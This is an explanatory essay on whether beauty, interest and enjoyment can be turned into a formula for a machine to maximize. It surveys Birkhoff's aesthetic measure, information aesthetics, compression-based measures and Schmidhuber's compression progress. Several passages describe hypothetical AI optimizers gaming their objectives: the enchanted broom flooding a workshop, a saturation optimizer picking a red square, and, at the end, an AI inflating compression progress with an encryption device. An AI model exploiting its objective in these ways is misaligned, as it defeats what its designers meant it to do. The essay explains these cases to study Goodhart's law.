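# Can beauty, interest and enjoyment be written as a formula for a machine to maximize?

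## What a usable formula would have to do

Since the 1930s, mathematicians, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed formulas that score how beautiful, interesting or enjoyable something is. The best-known early formula, from the American mathematician George David Birkhoff's *Aesthetic Measure* (1933), divides order by complexity. In the 1950s and 1960s, Abraham Moles and Max Bense used information theory to analyze works by their redundancy and complexity. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on large collections of human ratings. *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of this field, commonly called computational aesthetics.

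A researcher can use a score as a description, computing it for a vase or a melody and comparing the result with what people think. A score can also be the goal of a program that searches through millions of images or tunes for the one that scores highest. It then matters a great deal whether the formula is right about that particular image or tune. Any process that searches in this way is an *optimizer*, and the function it maximizes is its *objective*.

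### Beauty, interest and enjoyment

Suppose a woman spends a hot afternoon in an art museum. She stands longest in front of Goya's painting of Saturn devouring his child, which she finds gruesome but cannot stop looking at. She thinks a Monet is the most beautiful picture in the building. She most enjoys the cold lemonade in the café. A program planning her next visit would choose a different afternoon depending on whether it maximized interest, beauty or enjoyment.

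Interest here means the urge to keep attending to something and learn more about it. Enjoyment is how good an experience feels while it lasts. Beauty is harder to define, because people who call a thing beautiful usually think they are judging the thing and not just reporting their own state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) traces one version of this contrast to Immanuel Kant, who separated judgments of taste, in which we claim everyone's agreement, from merely subjective judgments that something is agreeable. Someone can find lemonade agreeable, for example, without claiming that anyone else has to like it.

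Experiments show that interest and enjoyment can be separate, though they sometimes rise together. Turner (2006), in *Comparing Two Appraisal Models of Interest*, had 77 students rate thirteen paintings, including the Goya. The more disturbing a student found a painting, the more interesting and less enjoyable it tended to be, and interest had no detectable relation to enjoyment. In a second experiment, with 83 students and a different mix of twenty paintings, interest and enjoyment rose together.

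Beauty and pleasantness are more closely related. In *Berlyne Revisited*, Marin, Lampatz and colleagues (2016) asked separate groups of women to rate the same pictures for one or the other. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.91 for photographs of everyday scenes and 0.73 for paintings, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. In the paintings, complexity had a modest correlation with beauty (0.26, after adjusting for familiarity), but its correlation with pleasantness was slightly negative and too weak to distinguish from zero. Fayn, MacCann and colleagues (2015) offer a reason in *Aesthetic Emotions and Aesthetic People*: pleasure comes with ease of understanding, whereas interest and beauty involve some effort to understand. If they are right, a formula that fits one of the three will not necessarily fit the other two.

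### What an optimizer needs from a theory

A usable formula would have to compare any two outcomes the machine might produce, whereas a critic can call one sonata sublime and another charming without ranking them. *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a Stanford talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of advanced AI, illustrates why the comparisons should reduce to a single number. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will pay for taxi rides in a circle forever. Giving each city a numerical score and preferring the higher one prevents this. The formula would also have to score outcomes that no theorist of beauty had in mind, such as a blank canvas or a nine-hour hum, and settle disagreements between people. As Luo and colleagues point out, the same average rating can come from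 general agreement or from a public split between love and hate, and whoever writes the objective has to decide whether those count as equal.

The machine must also be able to compute the number from what it can observe. Enjoyment happens in a person, but a program has access only to pixels, sound files, ratings, and perhaps a record of clicks. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) note in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that a true goal may be unusable because it takes too long to compute, is hard to put into words, or is unknown. Designers then use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about.

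Finally, the number has to be right for the outcomes that score highest. Ordinary testing checks this requirement least, as an invented example shows. A designer notices that people prefer vivid photographs and uses color saturation, on a scale from 0 to 100, as a proxy for liking, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Picture | Saturation | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Photo A | 10 | 2 |
| Photo B | 20 | 3 |
| Photo C | 25 | 3 |
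| Photo D | 30 | 5 |
| Photo E | 40 | 5 |
| Photo F | 45 | 7 |
| Photo G | 50 | 6 |
| Photo H | 60 | 8 |
| Photo I, colors boosted | 75 | 6 |
| Photo J, colors boosted further | 90 | 3 |
| Plain red square | 100 | 1 |

Over the eight ordinary photographs, A to H, the correlation between saturation and liking is 0.96, which most psychologists would consider very high. An optimizer that can choose only among those eight returns Photo H, the one people like best. An optimizer that can choose from the whole table returns the red square, the one they like least. The correlation over all eleven pictures is close to zero, so a designer who had collected ratings for the last three rows would have seen the problem. But pictures like those are rare in practice. If only the red square is added to a thousand photographs in the same proportions as A to H, the correlation is still about 0.94, and the optimizer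 still returns the red square. The red square is a *degenerate optimum*, an outcome that scores at or near the top of a measure but has little of the value the measure was meant to track.

MIRI's talk makes the same point with the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. A robot receives a score of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This formula works when those are the only two outcomes available. Once the robot can also keep pouring, the same formula leads it to flood the workshop, because the formula has no term for the state of the floor and each extra bucket makes it very slightly more certain that the cauldron is full.

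### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described a version of it in 1975. A measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone pushes hard to raise the measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

This can happen in more than one way. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, describes a mild case in which a coach drafts basketball players on height alone. Height and skill are imperfectly related, so the tallest candidate will usually be less skilled than their height suggests. The red square is an example of a more severe case, which the essay calls extremal, where the search goes beyond the range in which the correlation held and reaches cases that behave quite differently. In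 *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call the common result over-optimization, which means using a metric to the point where more of it does no good or does harm.

Some proxies stay informative all the way up, so the goal reaches its maximum along with the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats these as a separate category. Whether a proxy belongs there depends heavily on how often it makes very large errors, and there are theorems on this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for cases where huge errors are not too rare. A correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal justifies selecting roughly the top half of the candidates and no finer, 0.99 justifies selecting the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would take 0.99995. A program that keeps one picture out of a million is far more selective than that.

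### Entropy, description length and Kolmogorov complexity

Saturation is a crude measure, and most serious proposals rely on deeper properties, such as how much pattern an object contains. Information theory provides terms for describing pattern. Below are the first twenty symbols of three strings, each 10,000 symbols long.

- All zeros: 00000000000000000000
- Coin flips: 01101000111010110010
- The digits of π in binary: 11001001000011111101

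*Entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is a property of the source of a string, not of the string itself. An outcome with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits of surprise, and the entropy is the average surprise over everything the source might produce. It is also the lowest average number of bits per message that any code can achieve. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip, so 10,000 flips have 10,000 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits per flip. A source that can emit only zeros has no entropy, and neither does one that emits the digits of π, because neither involves chance.

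This doesn't account for patterns. A fair coin is exactly as likely to produce twenty zeros as the jumble on the second line, about one chance in a million either way, so both carry 20 bits of surprise even though only the zeros have a pattern.

*Kolmogorov complexity* captures the difference. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) work through similar strings in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. The program for the zeros needs only a fixed instruction to print 0 repeatedly and the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits to write. The digits of π need a somewhat longer instruction and the same 14 bits. The coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than one that quotes them in full, because short programs are scarce, and fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than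 ten bits. The choice of programming language changes the answer by at most a constant, which dominates the result for a string of twenty symbols but matters less as strings grow longer.

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. No program can take any string and return the length of its shortest description, so an objective that contains this quantity fails the requirement that a machine can compute it. Grünwald and Vitányi describe the usual substitute, which is to run an ordinary compression program such as gzip and count the bits in the compressed file. This gives a *description length*, the number of bits needed to store data with the best method the observer has. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* bases this measure on the idea that any regularity an observer detects can shorten the description. For example, someone who knows English grammar can store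 an English text in fewer bits.

| String of 10,000 symbols | Entropy of its source | Kolmogorov complexity | Description length with gzip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 bits | About 14 bits plus a short fixed program | A few hundred bits |
| Coin flips | 10,000 bits | About 10,000 bits | About 10,000 bits |
| Digits of π | 0 bits | About 14 bits plus a fixed program | About 10,000 bits |

In the last row, gzip finds no pattern in the digits of π, so they look like noise to an observer with only gzip. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats this dependence on the observer as basic. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but its output looks random to anyone with realistic computing power who lacks the key. Music may well be similar, with one listener hearing order where another hears noise. Some later theories build on this by scoring the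 bits an observer saves while learning, a quantity called compression progress.

No single column looks much like beauty or interest. A program that maximized any of these bit counts over images would produce television static, and one that minimized it would produce a blank screen. Similarly, Finzi and colleagues observe that when the pixels in photographs of animals are shuffled, the entropy is high but there is almost nothing left to learn. What people care about seems to lie between these extremes, and most of the formulas in this tradition are attempts to locate it.

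### Predicting, explaining and constituting

People who propose a formula may claim that it *predicts* the ratings people will give, that it *explains* what causes those ratings, or that it states what the value *consists in*, so that being beautiful simply is scoring high. Different evidence bears on each claim.

A formula's predictions should be tested on ratings that were not used to build it, preferably from other people and about other kinds of object. It also helps to check what the data recorded. For example, Luo and colleagues mention a 2004 study, often listed among the early work on photographic beauty, whose labels recorded whether a professional or a home user had taken each picture.

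A formula that predicts well may still explain nothing. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) shows that a wrong model can sometimes predict better than the correct one. The expected squared error on a new case is the sum of irreducible noise, the square of the model's systematic error, and the variance from fitting it to a limited sample. A model that is too simple has more systematic error, but its variance may be so much lower that its total error is smaller. Evidence for an explanation therefore has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from experiments that change only the supposed cause. Turner describes one by the psychologist Paul Silvia, in which readers found an obscure poem more interesting if they were given help with its meaning. Response times and brain recordings can also help if rival explanations predict different results.

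This distinction matters in practice for an optimizer because it changes things instead of sorting them. Perhaps people like the vivid photographs in the invented table because skilled photographers took them, and skilled photographers go out at sunset, when colors are vivid. Saturation would then predict liking well, but turning up the saturation of a dull photograph wouldn't make people like it more.

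The claim that a formula states what beauty consists in is philosophical, and no correlation can establish it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Art* separates two questions: what makes aesthetic value aesthetic, and what makes it a value. A popular answer to the second is hedonism, the view that an object's aesthetic value is grounded in the pleasure people take in the right kind of experience of it. Peacocke (2020) sets out this view in *Let's be Liberal* in order to propose an alternative. A hedonist who wanted a formula would need to define pleasure and say which experiences are of the right kind. Philosophers test such claims with arguments and cases, including imaginary ones. In a famous case from 1790, Kant wrote that if a poem failed to please him and someone proved from the critics' rules that it was beautiful, he would sooner believe that the rules were false.

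The red square is a similar test case. Anyone who holds that beauty consists in saturation must either accept that the red square is the most beautiful picture in the table or give up the theory. A person who uses saturation only as a predictor doesn't face this choice, because they can say that it works for ordinary photographs.

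## Formulas that score the object: Birkhoff and his successors

Birkhoff was a Harvard mathematician best known for his work on dynamical systems. He became curious about beauty while listening to music, when he noticed how much depended on the pattern of the notes, and he published *Aesthetic Measure* almost thirty years later. Douchová (2015), in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*, describes the three stages into which he divided an aesthetic experience. First comes an effort of attention, which grows with the object's complexity. Then comes a feeling of value that rewards the effort. Finally the person realizes that the object has some harmony, symmetry or order. If attention is the cost and order is what pays for it, the aesthetic measure M is the return on each unit of effort:

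M = O / C

Birkhoff measured the complexity C by counting the parts that each need a separate act of attention, such as the notes of a melody or the edges of a tile. He measured the order O by adding points for pleasant features such as repetition, symmetry and balance, and subtracting points for unpleasant ones such as dissonance or lack of clarity.

Birkhoff gave points only for what he called formal associations, which follow from the basic properties of the object. He called everything else an object brings to mind, including its use and meaning, connotative and left it out. The usefulness of a shape, for example, was "entirely outside of the scope of the theory." In *Birkhoff on Aesthetic Measure*, a review of Birkhoff's book, Garabedian (1934) quotes him as having "no intention of denying the transcendent importance of the connotative side." But Birkhoff thought the formula could be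 applied quantitatively only to the formal side.

Birkhoff wrote separate rules for each narrow class of object. He compared polygons of similar size and ignored their color and material, and he scored a vase by its outline without handles or spout. According to Futility Closet's *Graceful Figures* (2011), a Ming jar came first among eight vases with M = 0.80, the major triad was the best chord, and the opening of Coleridge's "Kubla Khan" scored 0.83. These numbers have no common scale, so a machine could not use M to choose between a tile and a melody. Garabedian mentions chord sequences with measures of 15 and 16, whereas no polygon can score above 1.5.

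### The best possible polygon

Polygons are the simplest class, and Birkhoff scored ninety of them with this formula:

M = (V + E + R + HV − F) / C

- **C** is the number of straight lines on which the edges lie.
- **V** is 1 if the left half mirrors the right half, and 0 otherwise.
- **E** is 1 if the shape looks balanced, meaning that its center of balance lies at least a sixth of the shape's width in from either side. It falls to 0 for a less stable shape and −1 for one that seems about to topple.
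- **R** measures rotational symmetry. If a shape with vertical symmetry fits onto itself in q positions during a full turn, R is q/2, up to a maximum of 3. Shapes that rotate onto themselves but have no vertical symmetry usually get 1 or 0.
- **HV** is 2 if every edge is horizontal or vertical, 1 for certain looser fits to a grid, and 0 otherwise.
- **F** is a penalty of 1 for one fault and 2 for several. Faults include angles under 20 degrees, corners that nearly touch, and a symmetry that just misses.

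A six-pointed star standing on one of its points has twelve edges, but they lie on only six lines, so C = 6. It is symmetrical and balanced, so V = 1 and E = 1. It fits onto itself in six positions, so R = 3. Its edges fit a grid that includes diagonals, which gives HV = 1, and it has no faults. The order is 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 6, and M = 6/6 = 1.

An upright square also has V = 1 and E = 1. It fits onto itself in four positions, so R = 2, and all its edges are horizontal or vertical, so HV = 2. Its order is therefore 6 as well, but its edges lie on only four lines, so M = 6/4 = 1.5.

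| Shape | V | E | R | HV | F | Order | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Upright rectangle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Square on its corner | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Equilateral triangle | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.17 |
| Six-pointed star | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

No polygon scores higher than the upright square, which scores 6/4, or 1.5. The highest possible values of V, E, R and HV add up to 7, so a shape with five or more lines scores at most 7/5, or 1.4. The best triangle, the equilateral, scores 3.5/3, or 7/6. A shape on four lines fits onto itself in at most four positions, which limits R to 2 and the order to 6, and only the upright square reaches 6.

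Birkhoff himself stated as a "theorem" (the quotation marks are his) that the square with horizontal sides is the best of all possible polygons, but he immediately added that such mathematical treatment "becomes a mere game if carried too far."

His unease is understandable, because the number of lines the formula counts is only a proxy for the effort of attention. A regular polygon with a hundred sides can't score above 7/100, yet it looks like a circle, which people take in at a glance.

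### Multiplying order by complexity

Because M is order divided by complexity, an object with ten times as much of both as another gets the same score. A cathedral could therefore score the same as a bathroom tile. Some of the critics Douchová surveys conclude that Birkhoff measured aesthetic efficiency rather than aesthetic quality. They also object that complexity can only lower an object's score in his formula.

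The psychologist Hans Eysenck ran experiments on the formula in the early 1940s and proposed multiplying instead:

M = O × C

In *Correlation Between Human Aesthetic Judgement and Spatial Complexity Measure*, Javaheri Javid, Blackwell and colleagues cite this product of order and complexity as the main alternative to Birkhoff's ratio. A blank page now scores zero because it has no complexity. But the score can rise without limit as complexity increases. With Birkhoff's terms for polygons, the square scores 6 × 4 = 24 and the star 6 × 6 = 36. A regular polygon with a hundred sides keeps at least 3 points of order even after the maximum penalty, so it scores at least 300, and one with a million sides scores at least 3 million. Since no polygon has the highest possible score, an optimizer would keep adding sides until it ran out of memory, long after the shape had become indistinguishable from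 a circle.

The product also doesn't reflect the balance between order and complexity, a weakness that Monoskop's *Information aesthetics* points out. An object with an order of 1 and a complexity of 10 gets the same score as one with an order of 5 and a complexity of 2.

A product of two quantities has a useful peak only if more of one means less of the other. This is true of order and complexity as information theory defines them, but not necessarily as Birkhoff defined them.

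### Information aesthetics

Shannon's theory seemed to make it possible to calculate order and complexity without inventing new rules for every class of object. From the late 1950s, two groups in Europe tried to use it to build an objective science of art. The philosopher Max Bense led one in Stuttgart, and in *Small Abstract Aesthetics* he called the approach "research, not interpretation." Abraham Moles, who had doctorates in physics and psychology, led the other in Strasbourg.

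In the retrospective *Information Aesthetics*, Nake (2012), a computer artist who took part in the movement, compares its goal to a thermometer. Someone who comes in from the cold may find a room too hot while the people already inside feel chilly, but the thermometer reads 21 degrees for everyone. Nake also sees the program as a reaction against Nazi Germany, which had used aesthetics so effectively that many intellectuals no longer wanted emotion in the subject.

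Rul Gunzenhäuser, a mathematician in Bense's circle, gave the simplest translation of Birkhoff's formula. Treat each colored cell of a picture as a symbol. Complexity is the entropy H of the colors, and order is their redundancy, the fraction by which H falls short of its maximum. The measure is then

m = (1 − H/Hmax) / H = 1/H − 1/Hmax

Moles preferred the product of order and complexity. He expected people to place little value on completely predictable works, which he called banal, or completely unpredictable ones, which he called chaotic. With the same definitions, the product is H × (1 − H/Hmax), which is highest when the entropy is half its maximum.

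Pictures made only of black and white pixels show how the two versions differ.

| Share of black pixels | Entropy per pixel (bits) | Gunzenhäuser's ratio | Moles's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 11% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 11.4 | 0.07 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | about 47,000 | 0.00002 |

The ratio rises without limit as a picture approaches a blank sheet, and calculating it for a completely blank one would mean dividing by zero. The product peaks when the picture is 11 percent black or 11 percent white. A computer can calculate both the ratio and the product almost instantly because it only has to count pixels.

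Neither formula depends on where the pixels are. An ink drawing that covers 11 percent of the page gets the same score as the same amount of ink scattered at random. Javaheri Javid and colleagues demonstrate this with three patterns, one fully symmetrical, one partly structured and one random. Each is made of equal parts light gray, gray and black, so all three have an entropy of 1.585 bits.

Nake discovered the same thing when he tried to make art this way. In Toronto in the late 1960s, he wrote a program that maximized Gunzenhäuser's ratio within set limits on several of the movement's measures. It could return only the proportion of each color, which an enormous number of different images could share, so a second program had to decide where the colors went. Nake writes that he stopped believing in numerical aesthetics. His main theoretical objection is that entropy belongs to a source,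 so applying it to a single painting confuses one object with a whole class.

Bense's partial answer was to group small signs into larger ones, called supersigns, and count how much shorter the description became. His score was this reduction divided by the original amount of information. The score does depend on arrangement, but *Birkhoff's aesthetics, Arnheim's entropy* (Tabacchi and Termini, 2015) observes that it is highest for simple repeating patterns, which the paper calls "clearly boring."

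Javaheri Javid and colleagues instead measure how uncertain a pixel's color remains once its neighbor's color is known. The measure distinguishes their three patterns, averaging 1.39 bits for the symmetrical one, 1.41 for the partly structured one and 1.58 for the random one. It is computable and sensitive to arrangement. However, random static scores highest, so the measure can serve as the complexity term in a formula for beauty but not as the whole formula.

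### Compression as a measure of order

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, applies to single images and depends on how their parts are arranged. *Conceptualizing Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure Using Shannon Entropy and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Rigau, Feixas and Sbert, 2007) uses it to restate Birkhoff's ratio of order to complexity. Complexity is the number of bits the picture would need if only the proportions of its colors were known. Order is the number of those bits that the shortest program saves.

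A checkerboard of a million pixels, half black and half white, has an initial uncertainty of a million bits. A program of a few hundred bits can print it, so it scores above 0.999 out of a possible 1. Random static in the same two colors scores about zero. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so anyone using this ratio has to substitute an ordinary compression program. Rigau and colleagues applied their measures to paintings by Mondrian, Pollock and van Gogh. Tabacchi and Termini report that Mondrian's flat areas of color scored highest and Pollock's drips lowest.

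*Order* and *complexity* can be defined in many ways. A function called *birkhoff*, in a software package for analyzing cultural data, also computes O/C and refers users to the work of Rigau and colleagues, but it uses entropy as the order and the factor by which gzip shrinks the file as the complexity. Static gets the top score because it has the highest possible entropy and hardly shrinks at all. Two versions of the same formula therefore rank a checkerboard and static in opposite orders.

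The psychologist Rudolf Arnheim had complained about this kind of confusion in his book *Entropy and Art*. In information theory, total disorder carries the most information, yet people also speak of information as a kind of order. Together, these ideas imply that maximum disorder conveys maximum order, which Arnheim called "a Babylonian muddle."

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that people choose furniture in familiar styles because it saves mental work. Before they wrote a formula, the computer scientists Penousal Machado and Amílcar Cardoso replied in *Generation and Evaluation of Artworks* (1996) that if ease of processing were all that mattered, an empty white sheet would be more beautiful than any artwork. They proposed that the most beautiful images are complex but easy to process. Their example was a fractal, which has detail at every scale but repeats the same shapes, so a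 short mathematical formula can describe it.

They later expressed this as a ratio:

M = image complexity / processing complexity

McCormack (2022) describes the top of the fraction as a proxy for the complexity of the art and the bottom as a proxy for the process of making sense of it. According to *Aesthetic Classification and Sorting Based on Image Compression*, Machado and Cardoso estimated the top with JPEG, the common photo format, and the bottom with fractal compression, which builds each part of an image from altered copies of other parts. A program can calculate each complexity by dividing the error from compression by the factor by which the file shrinks.

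The highest scores therefore go to images that JPEG handles badly and a fractal compressor handles almost perfectly. As the fractal compressor's error approaches zero, the score grows without limit. The white sheet is a problem here too. Both compressors reproduce it exactly, so the ratio is zero divided by zero and the programmer has to choose its score. The measure is computable, and later researchers used it to evolve images, but it depends on the choice of compressors and their settings.

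### Measures that peak between order and randomness

Other measures are designed to give low scores to both a blank screen and static. They are meant to reflect how much large-scale pattern remains after fine random detail is ignored, which is sometimes called *structural complexity*.

One way to estimate it is to blur an image and then compress the result. Averaging black-and-white static over blocks of ten by ten pixels leaves nearly every block between 35 and 65 percent black. Rounding each block to black, gray or white then produces an almost uniform gray image, which compresses to very few bits. A photograph of a face keeps its main shapes under the same treatment, so it takes more bits to store.

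This is easy to compute once someone has chosen the size of the blocks. But the blurring removes nothing from an image in which each ten-by-ten block is solid black, gray or white, chosen at random. That image is as hard to compress as any blurred image can be, so it gets the maximum score, and an optimizer would return this coarser static.

*Logical depth*, which the physicist Charles Bennett proposed in the 1980s, measures time instead of length. An object's depth is roughly the number of steps that its shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of coin flips is shallow too, because its shortest program contains the whole string and copies it out. The digits of π are deeper because a short program has to calculate them. Bennett thought that a deep object, such as a living organism, contains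 evidence of a long process.

The deepest objects aren't attractive either, although depth sounds closer to what people admire in art. An example is the first 10,000-bit string, in numerical order, that no program shorter than 10,000 bits can print within a trillion steps. Such a string must exist, because there are fewer of these programs than 10,000-bit strings. A short program can find it by searching, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But by definition, any program shorter than 10,000 bits needs more than a trillion steps to print it, which makes it very deep. Anyone limited to a trillion steps can't compress the string, and to them it looks just like coin flips.

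Raising the limit from a trillion steps to any larger number gives an even deeper string that looks just as random. Logical depth is also uncomputable because finding it requires knowing the shortest program. The time an ordinary decompression program takes to rebuild a file is a computable but loose substitute.

### What the object's score leaves out

The upright square provably maximizes Birkhoff's measure, but the proof rests on his definitions and does not show whether anyone finds squares beautiful. When psychologists in the 1930s and 1940s asked volunteers, the answers mostly did not match the measure. Luo and colleagues make a similar distinction for entropy and other statistics. Computing these statistics describes a work, but it counts as aesthetic measurement only if someone explains how they represent aesthetic qualities or shows a testable relation to people's judgments.

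A proof can still count against a theory of what beauty is, just as the red square counts against the theory that beauty is saturation. By Gunzenhäuser's ratio, a white sheet with one black speck is more beautiful than any drawing.

A formula's agreement with famous works is weaker evidence than it seems, because its rules may have come from those works. Garabedian argued that Birkhoff's chapters on harmony and melody restated rules musicians had already worked out by studying the masters, so it was "only natural" that no good melody had a low M. Some of the numbers in the polygon formula are also arbitrary. Birkhoff introduced limits like the 20-degree angle with the phrase "for definiteness we shall demand."

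Birkhoff deliberately left out the observer so that culture and education couldn't affect the score. But people differ in the order they can see, so a single score for each object can't fit everyone. Douchová suggests that a mathematician may enjoy symmetries that mean little to others, and notes that artists in experiments tended to prefer less regular patterns.

Herbert Franke, another member of the information aesthetics movement, tried to bring the observer back by tying the score to a human limit. As Javaheri Javid and colleagues explain, he believed that conscious working memory can take in about 16 bits of visual information per second, and he advised artists to supply information at that rate. But a lamp turned on or off by a fair coin toss 16 times a second would also supply information at that rate.

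These formulas also leave out the object's history. A painting from 1650 and a perfect copy from last week contain the same shapes and colors, so every formula in this family gives them the same score. Even logical depth, which measures how quickly a very short program could produce the object, does not depend on how the object was actually made. The philosophers Frank Sibley and Kendall Walton developed broader arguments against deriving aesthetic qualities from features like shape and color alone.

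The loss of meaning troubled Garabedian most. He doubted that any analysis of the first movement of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony could be adequate if it ignored the measures of rest, where the effect comes from silence. He thought the crucial test of a poem was how deeply it stirs the reader, and that separating its form from its content could explain little of this. Birkhoff's measure of poetry scores only the sound of the words, so nonsense syllables with the same sound pattern as the opening of "Kubla Khan" would get the same score, 0.83.

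## Formulas that score what the observer learns: compression progress

Birkhoff left the observer out of his formula so that a vase would have the same score for everyone. In the theory of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who began designing curious programs around 1990, the score depends on the observer. A song has different scores for a listener hearing it for the first time, the same listener a month later, and someone who grew up with different music. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) argues that this idea explains much of beauty, curiosity, art, science and humor.

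The theory treats learning as compression. For example, Newton's law of gravity is a short rule that greatly shortens the record of a thousand falling apples, because someone who knows it only has to note how each apple started and any small deviations from the law. The number of bits an observer saves by learning such a rule is called *compression progress*.

### How the reward works

The agent in Schmidhuber's framework repeats four steps:

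1. It stores everything it observes and does. Schmidhuber estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of input at about 100,000 bits per second, comparable to a movie of reasonable quality.
2. It spends some of its computing time looking for a shorter description of this history, for instance by training a neural network to predict some parts from others.
3. It receives a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved.
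4. It learns which actions tend to bring this reward, and chooses those.

If h is the history so far and C is the number of bits a compressor needs to store it, the simplest version of the reward is

reward = C(old compressor, h) − C(new compressor, h)

Both versions have to compress the same history, including what the agent has just seen. The agent is therefore not penalized when a new observation makes its history longer, and it receives a reward only when its compressor improves.

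Beauty and interest are different quantities in this theory. Among things that an observer considers comparable, such as two faces, the more beautiful is the one that this observer can describe in fewer bits. (One sentence in the paper makes beauty proportional to the number of bits, but the examples all run the other way.) Interest is the rate at which beauty increases, or in symbols

I ∝ ∂B/∂t

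where B is beauty and t is time. An invented example shows how the two come apart. The table gives the number of bits a listener needs to store three recordings after each hearing.

| Hearing | Silence | Static | New song | Bits saved on the song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1,000 | 900 | – |
| Second | 10 | 1,000 | 600 | 300 |
| Third | 10 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Fourth | 10 | 1,000 | 350 | 50 |
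| Fifth | 10 | 1,000 | 350 | 0 |

The song is most interesting at the second hearing. By the fifth, it is as beautiful as it will ever be to this listener, but completely boring. Silence takes the fewest bits, so it would be more beautiful than any song if the comparison were not restricted to comparable things. Schmidhuber lets each observer decide what is comparable. That is reasonable in a description of human taste, but a program that has to rank every possible outcome would need a rule.

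### Darkness, static and the ideal ratio

An agent that always sits in the dark soon predicts its input perfectly, while one watching a screen of white noise can never predict it. Schmidhuber calls both situations boring because neither leaves room for further progress. Watching Franke's lamp, which a coin toss turns on or off 16 times a second, would bring no reward either.

Schmidhuber writes that his theory does not need an objective "ideal ratio" between the expected and the unexpected, because the best mixture depends on what the observer knows and how fast it can learn. Moles and Bense had looked for the right mixture of order and complexity in the work itself. Schmidhuber's example is Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music, which he thinks is less popular than pop because many listeners can't find its structure. He says that people who have studied its rules tend to appreciate it more.

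Most of his evidence is informal. When he learned to juggle as an adult, he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved. He also drew a woman's face and a butterfly with simple geometric constructions, and reports that people who understand how the butterfly was made tend to appreciate it more. But those people have also looked at it for longer and know that it is clever, so the comparison doesn't show that compression is the cause. He proposed asking volunteers whether learning feels most rewarding when their predictions improve fastest, and psychologists have since run experiments on learning progress.

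The theory covers less than its subtitle suggests. Schmidhuber is concerned only with rewards from learning, so he excludes the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day and the charm of a song that reminds someone of a first kiss. It is a theory of interest and of one kind of beauty, and it leaves out most of the enjoyment of things like lemonade.

A machine can compute the reward if its compressor is an ordinary program rather than the uncomputable ideal of Kolmogorov complexity. However, the computation is demanding because each measurement requires running two compressors over the entire history. Schmidhuber lists ways to measure progress with less computation as future work.

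### Error, information gain and learning progress

Compression progress developed out of simpler rewards for curiosity. Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded the agent more the worse its predictions were. This assumes that a predictor will improve wherever it makes mistakes, which is false for anything random, so the agent can get stuck watching television static.

His 1991 version rewarded *learning progress*, meaning improvement in the predictor. A second neural network learned to forecast how much the predictor would change. The predictor kept making errors on static, but static hardly changed it in the long run, so the second network could learn to expect little progress from static.

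A 1995 version used *information gain*, which is how far an observation moves the observer's probabilities over hypotheses. The formula adds up, over all the hypotheses,

new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability)

Suppose an observer thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it lands tails. That outcome had a probability of one in four, so it carries 2 bits of surprise. It also moves the observer from even odds to certainty that the coin is fair, an information gain of 1 bit. Every later flip carries 1 bit of surprise but no information gain, because the observer already knows the coin is fair.

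These measures often agree, but they count different things. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) note in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that learning progress depends on which task the designer chooses to score. Learning progress and information gain normally leave out the size of the observer's model. Compression progress includes it along with the data, so an observer that memorizes its data saves no space. Information gain also depends on the observer's list of hypotheses. For example, an observer that only counts how often digits follow one another will never learn anything from the digits of π.

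In a 1997 version, two programs bet against each other on the results of small computational experiments, and the loser paid the winner. Each program earned money by finding something it could predict and its opponent could not. The opponent could refuse a bet, so the same trick would stop earning money once the opponent had learned to refuse those bets.

### Yudkowsky's encryption device

Schmidhuber presented compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, he proposed it as the best and most moral goal for an AI and expected it to lead to science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, replied from the audience that the AI could score far higher by building a device that generates a secret key, encrypts a long, completely regular stream of data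 with it, and then reveals the key.

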